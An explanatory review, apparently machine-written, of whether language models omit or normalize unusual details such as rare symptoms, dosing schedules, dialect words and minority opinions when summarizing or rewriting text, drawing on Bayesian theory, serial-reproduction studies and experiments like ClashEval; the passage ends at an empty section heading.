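# Do language models keep the unusual details when they summarize and rewrite?

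## What it means for a summary or rewrite to lose a rare detail

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. People often use them to shorten or tidy existing text, such as medical records, court files, letters and essays. This existing text is called the *source*. Some of its content may be unusual, such as a fact few readers would expect, an opinion few people hold, or a word from one region. Models lose ordinary content too, so researchers have asked whether they drop unusual content, or turn it into something more ordinary, at a higher rate than they lose comparable ordinary content.

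Here is an invented source, a letter from a patient with arthritis to her doctor.

> Dear Dr Hale, My joints are no worse and I am sleeping. But ever since a fish supper on holiday, cold water burns my hands, and so does a can from the fridge. I still take 15 mg of methotrexate on Mondays. I have always been nesh but this is somthing else. You asked about the video appointments. The rest of our arthritis group like them. I would scrap them.

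Suppose the doctor's office wants a summary of the letter for the file, and that the patient had wanted help tidying the letter before she sent it. The two texts below are also invented examples, not model outputs, and they show different kinds of loss.

> Summary: The patient reports stable joints and good sleep. She takes methotrexate 15 mg daily and has always felt the cold. Her arthritis group likes the video appointments.

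> Rewrite: Dear Dr Hale, I am pleased to report that my joints are stable and I am sleeping well. Since eating fish on holiday, however, my hands have become very sensitive to cold. I continue to take 15 mg of methotrexate regularly. I have always felt the cold, but this is something else. My arthritis group finds the video appointments helpful, although I have some reservations.

The summary omits the odd symptom, burning on contact with cold things, and the rewrite replaces it with a common complaint that a doctor would probably pay little attention to. The burning is characteristic of ciguatera, a poisoning people get from eating certain fish. The review *Neurological Disturbances of Ciguatera Poisoning* reports it in 87% of 12,980 cases in French Polynesia. Medical writers also simplify this symptom. *Algal-dromes*, a review of illness from algal toxins, introduces it as a reversal of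 hot and cold before describing the burning, although a study of the symptom had found that patients' gross temperature perception was unaltered.

The summary gets the dose wrong by changing "on Mondays" to "daily". The British safety notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* tells prescribers that patients with these diseases should take the drug once a week, and mentions continuing reports of accidental overdose from more frequent dosing. The rewrite uses "regularly", which is true, but a reader can't work out the schedule from it.

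"Nesh" is a dialect word, used in the English Midlands and some neighbouring areas, for someone who feels the cold easily. The summary and the rewrite both keep roughly its meaning but lose the word. The summary also gives the group's opinion and leaves out hers, while the rewrite states hers more weakly.

### How a model gets from source to summary

*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. In use, the model builds its output one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. It takes in the source, the user's request and whatever output exists so far, and gives every possible next piece a probability. *Decoding* is the procedure that picks one piece from those probabilities. Then the cycle repeats. If $x$ stands for the source and the request, and $y_1,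 y_2, \ldots$ for the pieces of the output, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Decoding can take the most probable piece every time, or draw pieces at random in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose the model has written "She takes methotrexate 15 mg" and the next words could be "daily" or "on Mondays". The letter makes "on Mondays" more likely, but the model's training also affects the probabilities. The model's *prior* for a piece of content is the probability it gives that content before it reads the source. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes methods that separate the two influences by running the same model with and without the supplied text and comparing the probabilities. As a made-up example, the prior might be 0.6 for "daily" and 0.02 for "on Mondays", and reading the letter might change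 these to 0.1 and 0.85. The model would then usually keep the detail. If the letter changed them only to 0.5 and 0.4, the model would often write "daily" instead.

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word or passage, so unexpected text has high surprisal. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.6 gives a surprisal of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.02 gives about 3.9. *Typicality* is a looser term for how closely a text or detail matches what the model, or some stated reference collection, makes probable. Whether a detail is typical can depend on which collection is used. Naltrexone is best known as a treatment for addiction, at 50 mg a day or more, according to the trial report *Low-dose naltrexone for treatment of pain in patients with fibromyalgia*. But Driver and D’Souza (2023), in *Efficacy of Low-Dose Naltrexone and Predictors of Treatment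 Success or Discontinuation*, reviewed low-dose prescriptions for pain at the Mayo Clinic and found that the most common dose was 4.5 mg. A letter that mentions 4.5 mg would therefore be unusual among addiction records but typical among the pain clinic's.

A *knowledge conflict* is a case in which the source gives one answer and the model's training suggests another. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write computer code, tests for conflicts by asking the model a question without any context, recording the answer, and then supplying a context that contradicts it. Whether a conflict exists therefore depends on the model as well as the text. A model that has learned enough rheumatology should already answer that methotrexate is taken weekly, so the letter's dose creates no conflict for it. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* criticizes three existing benchmarks for labeling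 conflicts in advance without checking whether the text contradicts what the tested model has learned.

Developers usually follow the basic training with *preference training*, which pushes a model towards outputs that people or a learned scorer rate higher. This changes the model's probabilities again and may change which details it keeps.

### Faithful, and still missing something

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports everything in an output. *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies a strict version to single sentences, requiring the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim. "Daily" fails this check. "Her arthritis group likes the video appointments" passes, although it omits the patient's own view. "Has always felt the cold" also passes, because the check explicitly allows paraphrase of style.

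The rewrite's "very sensitive to cold" is harder to classify. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit support. A sentence has explicit support if the source implies it and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it. It has implicit support if the source implies it but lacks such equivalents. Burning from cold water arguably implies sensitivity to cold, so the sentence would count as at least implicitly supported, though it is much less informative than what she wrote. This is *normalization*, the replacement of unusual content or wording with a more usual version, and a faithfulness check can miss much of it.

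*Coverage* is the share of the source's relevant content that appears in the output. Only relevant content counts, because a summary that kept everything would be a copy. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same stays. By its automatic labelling, 63.5% of the sentences had no counterpart in the summary. A measure that ignores relevance can be unreliable. When *Focus On Facts* (2026), a paper on comparing texts by their factual content, trained a similarity measure to reward near-complete retention of facts, the measure's correlation with experts' ratings of consistency on 1,600 news summaries fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

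Here, *omission* means leaving out source content that the output should have contained. Lin and colleagues likewise count a sentence as omitted only if it belongs in the summary and the summary does not cover it. Judging what belongs is hard even for professionals. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions flagged by the OmitEHR system. Of these, 141 were clinically meaningful according to at least one clinician, but only 71 according to both.

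### Three senses of "rare"

A detail can be rare because it is unlikely in the real world, because the writer mentions it only once, or because its spelling, dialect or voice is unusual. The details in the letter are rare in different ways.

| Detail in the letter | Improbable in the world | Mentioned once in the source | Unusual in form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold things burn her hands | Yes | No, two examples | No |
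| Methotrexate on Mondays | No | Yes | No |
| "Nesh" | No | Yes | Yes |
| She would scrap video appointments | Yes, within her group | Yes | No |

Being rare in the source and being rare in the world can have opposite effects on a detail's importance. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (Peyrard, 2018) treats a text as a collection of small units of information and derives, from a few requirements, a formula for how much a summary should favour each unit. A unit's importance is proportional to $d^{\alpha}/k^{\beta}$, where $d$ is its probability in the source, $k$ is its probability in the reader's background knowledge, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. Suppose joint pain and burning hands each have probability 0.1 in the letter, while the doctor's background knowledge gives them 0.05 and 0.0005. With both weights at 1, the burning hands are a hundred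 times as important as the joint pain. But a detail mentioned only once has a small $d$, which lowers its importance. It is therefore awkward when a study mixes unexpected details with details mentioned only once.

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 American civil rights cases. The top five models scored below 0.2 out of 1 on information about related cases, settlements and monitoring. The researchers call these items rare in two senses, since few cases have them (only 8 of the 100 had settlement terms) and the documents in those cases mention them less often. The items also tend to come near the end, so the low scores don't show which kind of rarity was responsible, or whether rarity was responsible at all.

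A model's probability for a sentence is also an imperfect measure of how likely the event is in the world. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give higher probability to sentences about possible events than to sentences about impossible ones. They did worse when the possible event was atypical, and much worse when the word that made the other event impossible was related to the rest of the sentence, apparently because that relatedness can offset the effect of impossibility on the sentence's probability.

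Unusual form needs its own measurements. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) records a word's overall frequency separately from its surprisal in context, and the letter shows why both might be useful. "Nesh" is rare almost anywhere, while "scrap" is a common word that is unexpected straight after the news that everyone else likes the appointments. Voice depends on patterns across a whole text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal narratives, contractions such as "don't" became less frequent in transcripts of speech but slightly more frequent in recollections that were already formal. Both kinds of text moved towards a common register, which is normalization in a stricter sense than making text more formal.

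### Selective loss as a difference of two rates

*Selective loss* is a higher rate of omission or normalization for unusual content than for ordinary content of equal importance. As a quantity, it is one rate minus the other:

$$\text{selective loss} = \frac{\text{unusual details lost}}{\text{all unusual details}} - \frac{\text{ordinary details lost}}{\text{all ordinary details}}$$

Suppose doctors pick out 100 unusual and 100 ordinary details from a pile of letters, and consider them equally important. One model's summaries lose 30 of the unusual details and 18 of the ordinary ones, so its selective loss is 12 percentage points. A second model's summaries lose 45 of the unusual details and 44 of the ordinary ones, so it is a much worse summarizer, but its selective loss is only 1 point. Counting only the lost unusual details would make the second model look more biased against them than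 the first.

The condition of equal importance matters because if the unusual details in a test are mostly trivial, a good summarizer will drop more of them and look biased. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) starts from a weather report that lists high winds, heavy rain, a high UV index, low visibility and a typhoon, and argues that a summarizer must consider how important each item is as well as how likely it is.

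Opinions raise the same difficulty. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of its questions from people in the United States, and asked each person whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. Comparing the two groups is the right approach, but a summary of 1,000 opinions has some reason to give less room to a view that few people hold, so part of the gap could be fair weighting. Measuring selective loss with importance held equal is a problem for benchmark design.

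### When the user wants normalization

The rewrite also changed "somthing" to "something", a correction the patient would presumably welcome. Some unusual content is wrong, and an odd detail may be more likely than an ordinary one to be a mistake. Users want normalization when it corrects a real error or makes a change they asked for, but not when it replaces something they meant to keep. Whether a change is wanted depends on the user's request. Replacing "nesh" would be appropriate if the patient had asked for a version that a doctor from abroad could follow, but not if she had asked for a spelling check. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, says that a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want substantive changes to its content.

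Researchers who study grammar correction already draw this distinction. "Fluency" correction permits free rewording, while "minimal-edit" correction fixes errors and leaves the rest alone. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that the standard minimal-edit tests penalize a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. It attributes models' tendency to produce fluent output partly to their training to predict the next word.

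Models can change correct wording even when clearly asked to leave it alone. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, told seven models to fix grammar and spelling and to return correct sentences unchanged, but the models still rewrote well-formed phrases. Explicitly banning paraphrase helped, but the models then corrected fewer errors. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, the share of its edits that matched human annotators' corrections rose from 45% to 56%, while the share of the annotators' corrections that it made fell from 47% to 28%. Across the seven models, this second share fell by 6 to 22 percentage points. An instruction that protected an unusual word like "nesh" in the letter would therefore, fairly often, also have left a misspelling like "somthing" uncorrected.

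The evidence on selective loss comes from theory, experiments that make one part of a source unlikely, faithfulness benchmarks, and comparisons of sources with their summaries. It also comes from studies of rewriting, changes to the decoding method, reports from hospitals and other workplaces, and attempts to train models differently.

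## Theory: when a text predictor should keep the unlikely, and why it may not

An unlikely detail in a source may be a mistake, so a model that rewrites the text should sometimes correct it. It may also be news to the reader, so a summary should favour it. If each version of a text is made from the last one, even a weak bias towards the usual will eventually remove the detail. Researchers have worked out each of these ideas mathematically.

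### An odd detail may be a mistake

Suppose a patient with arthritis writes that she takes her methotrexate "daily". Doctors prescribe it weekly for arthritis, so either she has written the wrong word or she is taking a dangerous amount. Suppose also, with made-up rates, that 1 patient in 1,000 really takes it daily and always says so, and that 1 in 500 of the others writes "daily" by mistake. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how common it is and by how well it accounts for the evidence. It gives the probability that she means what she wrote:

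$$P(\text{meant} \mid \text{written}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.002} \approx 0.33$$

If only 1 in 10,000 makes the mistake, the answer is about 0.91. The tipping point is roughly where the mistake is as common as the real thing.

In a million such letters, 1,000 patients would mean "daily" and 1,998 would write it by mistake. A rewriter that always outputs the likelier reading would change all 2,998 to "weekly", erasing every real overdose. It would be right two times in three, which is the best it could do without more information. A rewriter that kept "daily" in a random third of the letters would preserve about 333 of the real cases, but it would be right only 56% of the time. At the lower mistake rate, the choice is much easier. About 1,100 letters would say "daily", and leaving them all unchanged would preserve every real case along with about 100 mistakes.

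But being right as often as possible may be the wrong goal. Even if there is only a one-in-three chance that she means "daily", the rewriter should keep the word if erasing evidence of a real overdose is more than twice as bad as leaving a mistake in. Here it is surely far worse than that. The rewriter could also ask about the word, but this calculation doesn't include that option.

Repetition is also strong evidence that the writer means an unusual detail. If the patient writes "daily" in two places and slips are independent, the probability that she means it rises from 33% to 99.6%. The letter in the previous section gives two examples of cold things burning the patient's hands, so a Bayesian should hesitate to treat that symptom as a slip.

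Psychologists use the same reasoning to explain how people read. In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested how people interpret implausible sentences. People took these sentences literally less often when the surrounding material seemed to contain more errors, and more often when strange meanings were more common.

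Correcting errors well also requires detailed knowledge of the mistakes people make. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked people to correct sentences like "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed", where the slip could be in "gift" or in "are". People's corrections reflected how plausible each situation was and how often speakers make each kind of slip. Writing "are" for "is" is more common than dropping the "s" from "gifts", even though dropping the "s" changes fewer letters. Participants had to change every sentence, so the experiment can't show when people would leave an odd sentence alone.

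So far the mistake has been the writer's. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, apply Bayes' rule to the model's own task. Finding the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to maximizing

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

When only one output fits the input, as in copying a word, the first factor should be zero for every other output, so the prior probability should make no difference. But a trained network rarely gets these zeros exactly right, so several outputs remain possible and the more common ones have an advantage.

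In the previous section's example, the model gives "daily" a prior of 0.6 and "on Mondays" a prior of 0.02. If we ignore all other wordings, and the model treats the letter's text as 100 times likelier when "on Mondays" is the right output than when "daily" is, it gives "on Mondays" a probability of 77% and "daily" 23%. If it treats the text as only ten times likelier, "on Mondays" gets 25% and "daily" 75%. The letter is clear in both cases, so changing "on Mondays" to "daily" is an error, unlike correcting a probable slip.

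McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate when the right answer was improbable text. They expect models to behave like a system that calculates the two factors separately, but they don't claim that models actually do this.

If this is right, a model should rely more on its prior when the input is harder to process. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked seven models yes-or-no questions about sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", sometimes with sums scattered between the words. In four of six kinds of sentence, GPT-4o did worse on the implausible versions when it also had to solve the sums. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar pattern, but their accuracy stayed near 100%. For the other four models, the sums lowered accuracy by about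 the same amount whether the instructions said to solve them or ignore them. These models are no longer the strongest, and answering a question about one sentence is very different from summarizing a letter. Still, the direction of the effect fits the theory, and the results for o3-mini and o4-mini suggest that the effect can be very small in a capable model.

### A summary should favour what the reader does not expect

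Besides working out what the writer meant, a summarizer has to decide what deserves space, and an unlikely detail has an advantage in that decision. Peyrard's importance formula, used in the previous section, comes from three more basic quantities. These compare how a summary $S$, its source $D$ and the reader's background knowledge $K$ distribute probability over small units of information.

- *Redundancy* is the amount by which the summary falls short of spreading its space evenly over different units. It equals $H_{max} - H(S)$, where $H(S) = -\sum_i S_i \log S_i$ is the summary's entropy and $H_{max}$ is the highest possible entropy.
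- *Relevance* is $\sum_i S_i \log D_i$. It is high when the summary consists of units that are frequent in the source.
- *Informativeness* is $-\sum_i S_i \log K_i$. It is high when the summary consists of units to which the reader would have given a low probability.

Peyrard derives the formula, $d^{\alpha}/k^{\beta}$, from four requirements on a unit's share of the source, $d$, and its probability in the reader's background knowledge, $k$. A unit's weight should increase with $d$ when $k is fixed$ and decrease with $k$ when $d$ is fixed. The information measures must also be additive, and the weights must sum to one, so the formula is divided by a constant. No other family of functions meets these requirements. The best summary has the distribution closest to these weights. Finding it is equivalent to maximizing $\alpha$ times relevance plus $\beta$ times informativeness, minus redundancy.

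Here are two invented units, with weights before the division by the constant:

| | Routine unit | Odd unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source, $d$ | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability in the reader's background, $k$ | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Weight if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 20 |
| Weight if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The odd unit takes up a fifth as much of the source as the ordinary one, but the reader expects it a hundred times less, so it is 20 times as important. When $\beta$ is zero, only frequency in the source counts, and the ordinary unit is more important. The two tie when $\beta$ is about 0.35. A good summary should therefore often favour the unusual, but how often depends on $\beta$, which the theory does not specify.

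The evidence that human judges share this preference is fairly thin. Peyrard used single words as the units to score summaries that dozens of systems had produced for two news summarization contests, then compared the scores with human ratings of content. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.294 for the full formula, 0.212 for relevance alone and 0.091 for informativeness alone. But Peyrard gave every word in the source the same background probability, so the test provides little evidence about unusual content.

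A second, more useful test used summaries for readers who had already seen ten earlier articles, with the background probabilities taken from those articles. The full formula scored 0.211, compared with 0.192 for relevance alone. Words are crude units of information, so using them may have hidden a larger benefit.

A text predictor might learn from its training to favor newsworthy details, since people seldom write down the obvious. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, used sentences in which Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. If an earlier sentence calls her a surprising person, people tend to find the fork easier to process than the shovel by the end of the sentence. In nine open models, calling her surprising made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained the more probable word.

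Reasoning models did rate the fork as the more expected tool when the researchers asked them for an explicit judgment and the context contained a clear cue like "surprising". With subtler cues they often failed. Liu and colleagues point out that so many odd tools would suit a surprising person that no single one is likely to become more probable than the shovel. This matters less in summarization, where the source names the fork. Still, the result suggests that a model's next-word probabilities aren't automatically higher for words a reader would find informative, and that a model may need to reason about the reader to favor those words.

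### Small losses add up when each copy comes from the last

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, analyse chains in which each person reproduces the previous person's version from memory, as in Frederic Bartlett's experiments of the 1930s. For something measurable, such as the width of a drawn fish, each person's best guess is a compromise between what they saw, $x_n$, and the average they expect, $\mu_0$:

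$$x_{n+1} = \lambda x_n + (1 - \lambda)\mu_0 + \text{noise}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_x^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the errors in perception and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the widths the person expects. If $\sigma_x^2$ is a ninth of $\sigma_0^2$, $\lambda$ is 0.9, so on average 90% of any deviation from the expected width remains after each step. After 20 steps, about 12% is left ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). If $\lambda$ were 0.99, about 82% would be left. With perfect perception, $\lambda$ is 1 and there is no drift, so this argument, like that of McCoy and colleagues, depends on imperfect reading.

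Each step is sensible because, when perception is noisy, leaning towards the expected width makes guesses more accurate on average. But the next person treats the result as fresh evidence and leans the same way again.

To test this, Xu and Griffiths trained one group of students to expect fish averaging 3.66 cm wide and another to expect fish averaging 4.72 cm. Each student saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it, and the next student saw the result. The first students' reproductions averaged about 4.2 cm in both groups. By the 18th student, the averages were 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm. The group trained on wider fish produced wider ones, as predicted, but both averages had fallen below the widths the students had learned to expect. In another experiment, untrained students' reproductions drifted to 3.54 cm, and the researchers concluded that people already expect fish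 to be narrower than the ones in the training. A chain therefore drifts towards what its members already expect, which may differ from what an experimenter tried to teach them.

If each member of a chain picks an interpretation at random in proportion to its probability, then after many steps the outputs look like random draws from the shared prior, so they don't all end up average. Suppose 1 letter in 1,000 mentions burning hands under that prior. About 1 in 1,000 of the final letters will still mention them, but most of those letters will be about patients who never reported the symptom. Someone who counted symptoms across the whole collection would notice nothing wrong, even though the symptom had disappeared from the letters of nearly every patient who did report it. If each member instead picks the best estimate and reproduces it exactly, the texts all converge on the average, and the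 collection loses its variety as well.

The general result covers any kind of material, but the experiments used only fish widths. A detail in a letter usually either survives or disappears, so for text it makes more sense to treat the 90% as the chance that a detail survives each rewrite. The chance of surviving 20 rewrites is then also 12% if the rate stays constant. It may not, because a model could lose the vulnerable details in the first rewrite and keep the rest in later ones.

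### Real models are only roughly Bayesian

The arguments about mistakes and chains both assume a reader who combines evidence with a prior ideally. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models' probability judgments at least agree with one another. For example, one prompt might describe a news source's record and ask how likely its latest claim is to be true. Separate prompts would ask how likely the source is to be careful, how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful, and how likely it is if the source is careless. An ideal reasoner's direct answer would match the one calculated from the parts. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These gaps mostly varied from item to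 item, so they don't indicate a uniform bias in one direction.

Consistency is also a weaker requirement than correct updating, because a consistent model can still start from a poor prior. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on new evidence. Both studies concern judgments about probability, and a model's choice of words in a summary could be more or less Bayesian than those judgments. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that a Bayesian analysis can be useful even for a system that only roughly fits it, because the departures show what still needs explaining.

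### Where the arguments disagree, and how to tell which applies

Each argument depends on important assumptions. Correcting mistakes well requires knowing how often writers make them. Peyrard assumes that the source is right and that the summarizer knows what the reader knows. The analysis of chains assumes that everyone shares a prior and that nobody can look back at the original.

The sharpest disagreement is over rarity itself. In Bayes' rule a low prior counts against a detail, while in the importance formula a low background probability counts in its favour. There is a simple way to combine the two. Suppose a detail is true at rate $r$, a mistake produces it at rate $e$, both rates are small, and the reader's background probability equals $r$. Multiplying its importance by the probability that it is genuine gives

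$$\frac{d}{r} \times \frac{r}{r + e} = \frac{d}{r + e}.$$

For the odd unit in the table, a mistake rate of 1 in 500 lowers the weight from 20 to about 6.7, still well above the routine unit's 1. So a detail can be worth including in the summary even when it is probably a mistake. Rarer details get more weight, up to a ceiling of $d/e$, which is 10 in this example. The calculation leaves out the harm of passing on a false detail, which a summary can reduce by attributing the detail to the patient.

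This also means that a lost detail, on its own, is weak evidence about why the model lost it. Researchers would need to change one thing at a time and see how the losses respond:

| Change | If the model is correcting likely mistakes | If the model misreads towards its prior | If the model is judging importance to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the detail rarer in the world | Lost more often | Lost more often | Kept more often |
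| Say that someone has checked every fact in the source | Kept more often | Little change | Little change |
| Say that the reader already expects such details | Little change | Little change | Lost more often |
| Feed each output back in as the next source | Most losses in the first pass | Similar share lost at each pass | Odd details outlast routine ones |

Repeating the detail in the source would be a poor test, because all three explanations predict that the model will then keep it more often. Adding typos elsewhere is not much better. They should make a model that corrects mistakes change odd details more often, but they might also make the text harder to process and so increase misreading. Telling the model that someone has checked the facts avoids this problem because it leaves the source text unchanged.

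Some losses may not fit any of the columns. McCoy and colleagues analyse only training on next-word prediction, but preference training could separately push models towards typical text if the people who rate outputs prefer it.

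## Experiments that make one part of the source unlikely

To test whether a model loses details because they are unusual, researchers can make two versions of a source that differ only in how expected one detail is, then give the model the same task with each. If the model loses the unexpected detail more often, it probably does so because the detail is unexpected. Comparing real letters can't easily show this, because a letter that mentions an odd symptom may also be longer or worse written than one that doesn't.

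### Biographies with the name changed

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the nationality stated in a biography unlikely by changing the person's name. They took the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies and replaced each name with one from another country, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara. The text says only that he is a former athlete from France who won several French titles, but a summarization model called BART wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

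The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality that matched the new name instead of the nationality stated in the text. BART did so in 12.9% of its summaries. The rate was 27.1% for Asian names, 13.1% for European names, 3.7% for African names and 2.8% for names from the Americas.

To see whether BART's prior explained these differences, they gave it sentences stating a named person's citizenship, with the country left blank. BART filled in the matching country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of names from the Americas. Across countries, the more reliably BART linked names to a nationality, the more often its summaries replaced the stated one, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The replacement rate also varied with the rest of the biography. When the European name appeared in an Asian or African person's biography, BART replaced the stated nationality with a European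 one in 21% of cases, compared with 6% when it appeared in an American or European person's.

Memorized facts about famous people probably don't explain this, because names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with error rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French ones.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and its training. BART was trained to summarize on XSum, a noisy collection of news articles and summaries, and models trained on XSum tend to add unsupported facts. PEGASUS, also trained on XSum, copied longer stretches of the source and made the same error for only 4.6% of Asian names. In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) repeated the test while developing a training method to reduce the problem. The overall error rate was 5.6% for their version of BART and 0.8% for Flan-T5, a small instruction-following model from 2022.

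All these models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The results do show that what a model learned in training can override a fact stated plainly in the source when the model writes a summary. The test counted summaries that left out the nationality as correct, so the results can't show whether BART omitted unlikely nationalities more often than likely ones.

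### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) ran a related test on larger models, using questions instead of summaries. It put 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places to six models, first on their own and then with a document that contained the answer. Some versions of the document had an altered answer, with numbers multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10, years moved by up to a century, or names changed slightly or absurdly, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

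One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The correct answer, according to the original document, was 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With one, its answer depended on the figure in the document:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (the original figure) | 30 mg |
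| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the correct figure and one that was moderately too high, and otherwise went back to its own wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues plot two curves, across all the questions, of how often a model's answer follows the document. The first shows that models followed the document less often as the altered answer moved further from the truth. The second shows that they also followed it less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer before seeing the document. The slope of this second curve is between −0.1 and −0.45, depending on the subject. If the probability of the model's own answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model will follow the document 18 percentage points less often with a slope of −0.45, but only 4 points less often with a slope of −0.1.

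The curve for the size of the alteration is better evidence of cause, because the researchers chose the alterations but couldn't choose the model's confidence in its own answer. Questions that a model answers confidently may differ from other questions in many ways, including how clearly the document states the answer.

The altered answers were also all false, whereas someone who wants a summary will worry most about surprising content that is true. The closest equivalent in ClashEval is the set of questions that a model got wrong without the document but that the document answered correctly. On these, the six models gave the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time and their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither. So even in 2024, models usually accepted correct information that contradicted what they had learned.

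Adding four related documents made the models less reliable. The share of these questions on which Claude Opus gave the correct document's answer fell from 90% to 78%. Most of the additional errors matched neither the document nor the model's earlier answer, so they look more like confusion than a return to the prior. GPT-4o's share fell less, from 90% to 87%.

### Why a good answer can make a bad summary

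A model that answers questions is often right to reject an implausible document. If a web page gives the maximum dose of olanzapine as 300 mg, the model should not repeat that figure when asked for the limit. But if a patient writes that she takes 300 mg a day, a summary that says 30 mg hides a possible overdose. Changing "daily" to "weekly" in a patient's account of taking methotrexate could do the same.

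A change that improves question answering can make summaries worse. Wu and colleagues tried a correction that switches back to the model's own answer when that answer is relatively probable compared with the one based on the document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, mostly because it rejected more false documents. But it rejected correct documents in favour of its own wrong answers about four times as often as before.

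The wording of the prompt also affects this balance. GPT-4 followed the document less often when prompted to use its judgment than when prompted to use only the document. Under the looser prompt, its choice also depended more on its confidence in its own answer. A request for a summary is presumably closer to the strict prompt, which is a reason to expect fewer replaced facts in summaries than in answers to questions.

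Later models still have trouble reasoning from an unexpected statement. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a statement about cause and effect and asked a yes-or-no question that depended on it. When the statement was ordinary, such as that heavy rain causes floods, the models got at least 90% of the questions right. When it was unfamiliar, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they got 60% to 75% right. When it contradicted common knowledge, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

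This looks much worse than the ClashEval results, but the task is harder. A model has to accept the odd claim about deserts and combine it with ordinary knowledge about cacti to say whether heavy rain would then help cacti grow, while a summary only has to repeat the claim. The finding is more relevant to summaries that also interpret the source, such as a medical note that lists what the doctor should check next.

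### Where the remembered answer comes from

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, looked inside a model for the origin of answers that contradict a document. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose network is a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, a component that earlier research had linked to stored facts. The output of this component is a weighted sum,

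$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where each $v_j$ is a pattern fixed during training and $a_j$ is how strongly the current text activates it.

The researchers asked the model questions without any document and kept the answers it gave consistently. They sorted these answers by whether they contradicted an accurate passage on the same subject. In a group of middle and later layers, more of the $a_j$ were above zero for the answers that contradicted the passage. Scaling down the $a_j$ in those layers made the contradicting answers less probable.

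Because the researchers intervened in the network, this is better evidence than a correlation. But turning down part of a network could make almost any answer less probable, so the drop doesn't show that these layers are where remembered facts override a passage. The passages were also accurate, so answers that contradicted them were wrong. The extra activity might therefore be a sign of poor knowledge and appear even without a passage. The full ParamMute method also retrains the model, so its better scores on faithfulness tests don't establish the layers' role either.

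### Puzzles with a single right answer

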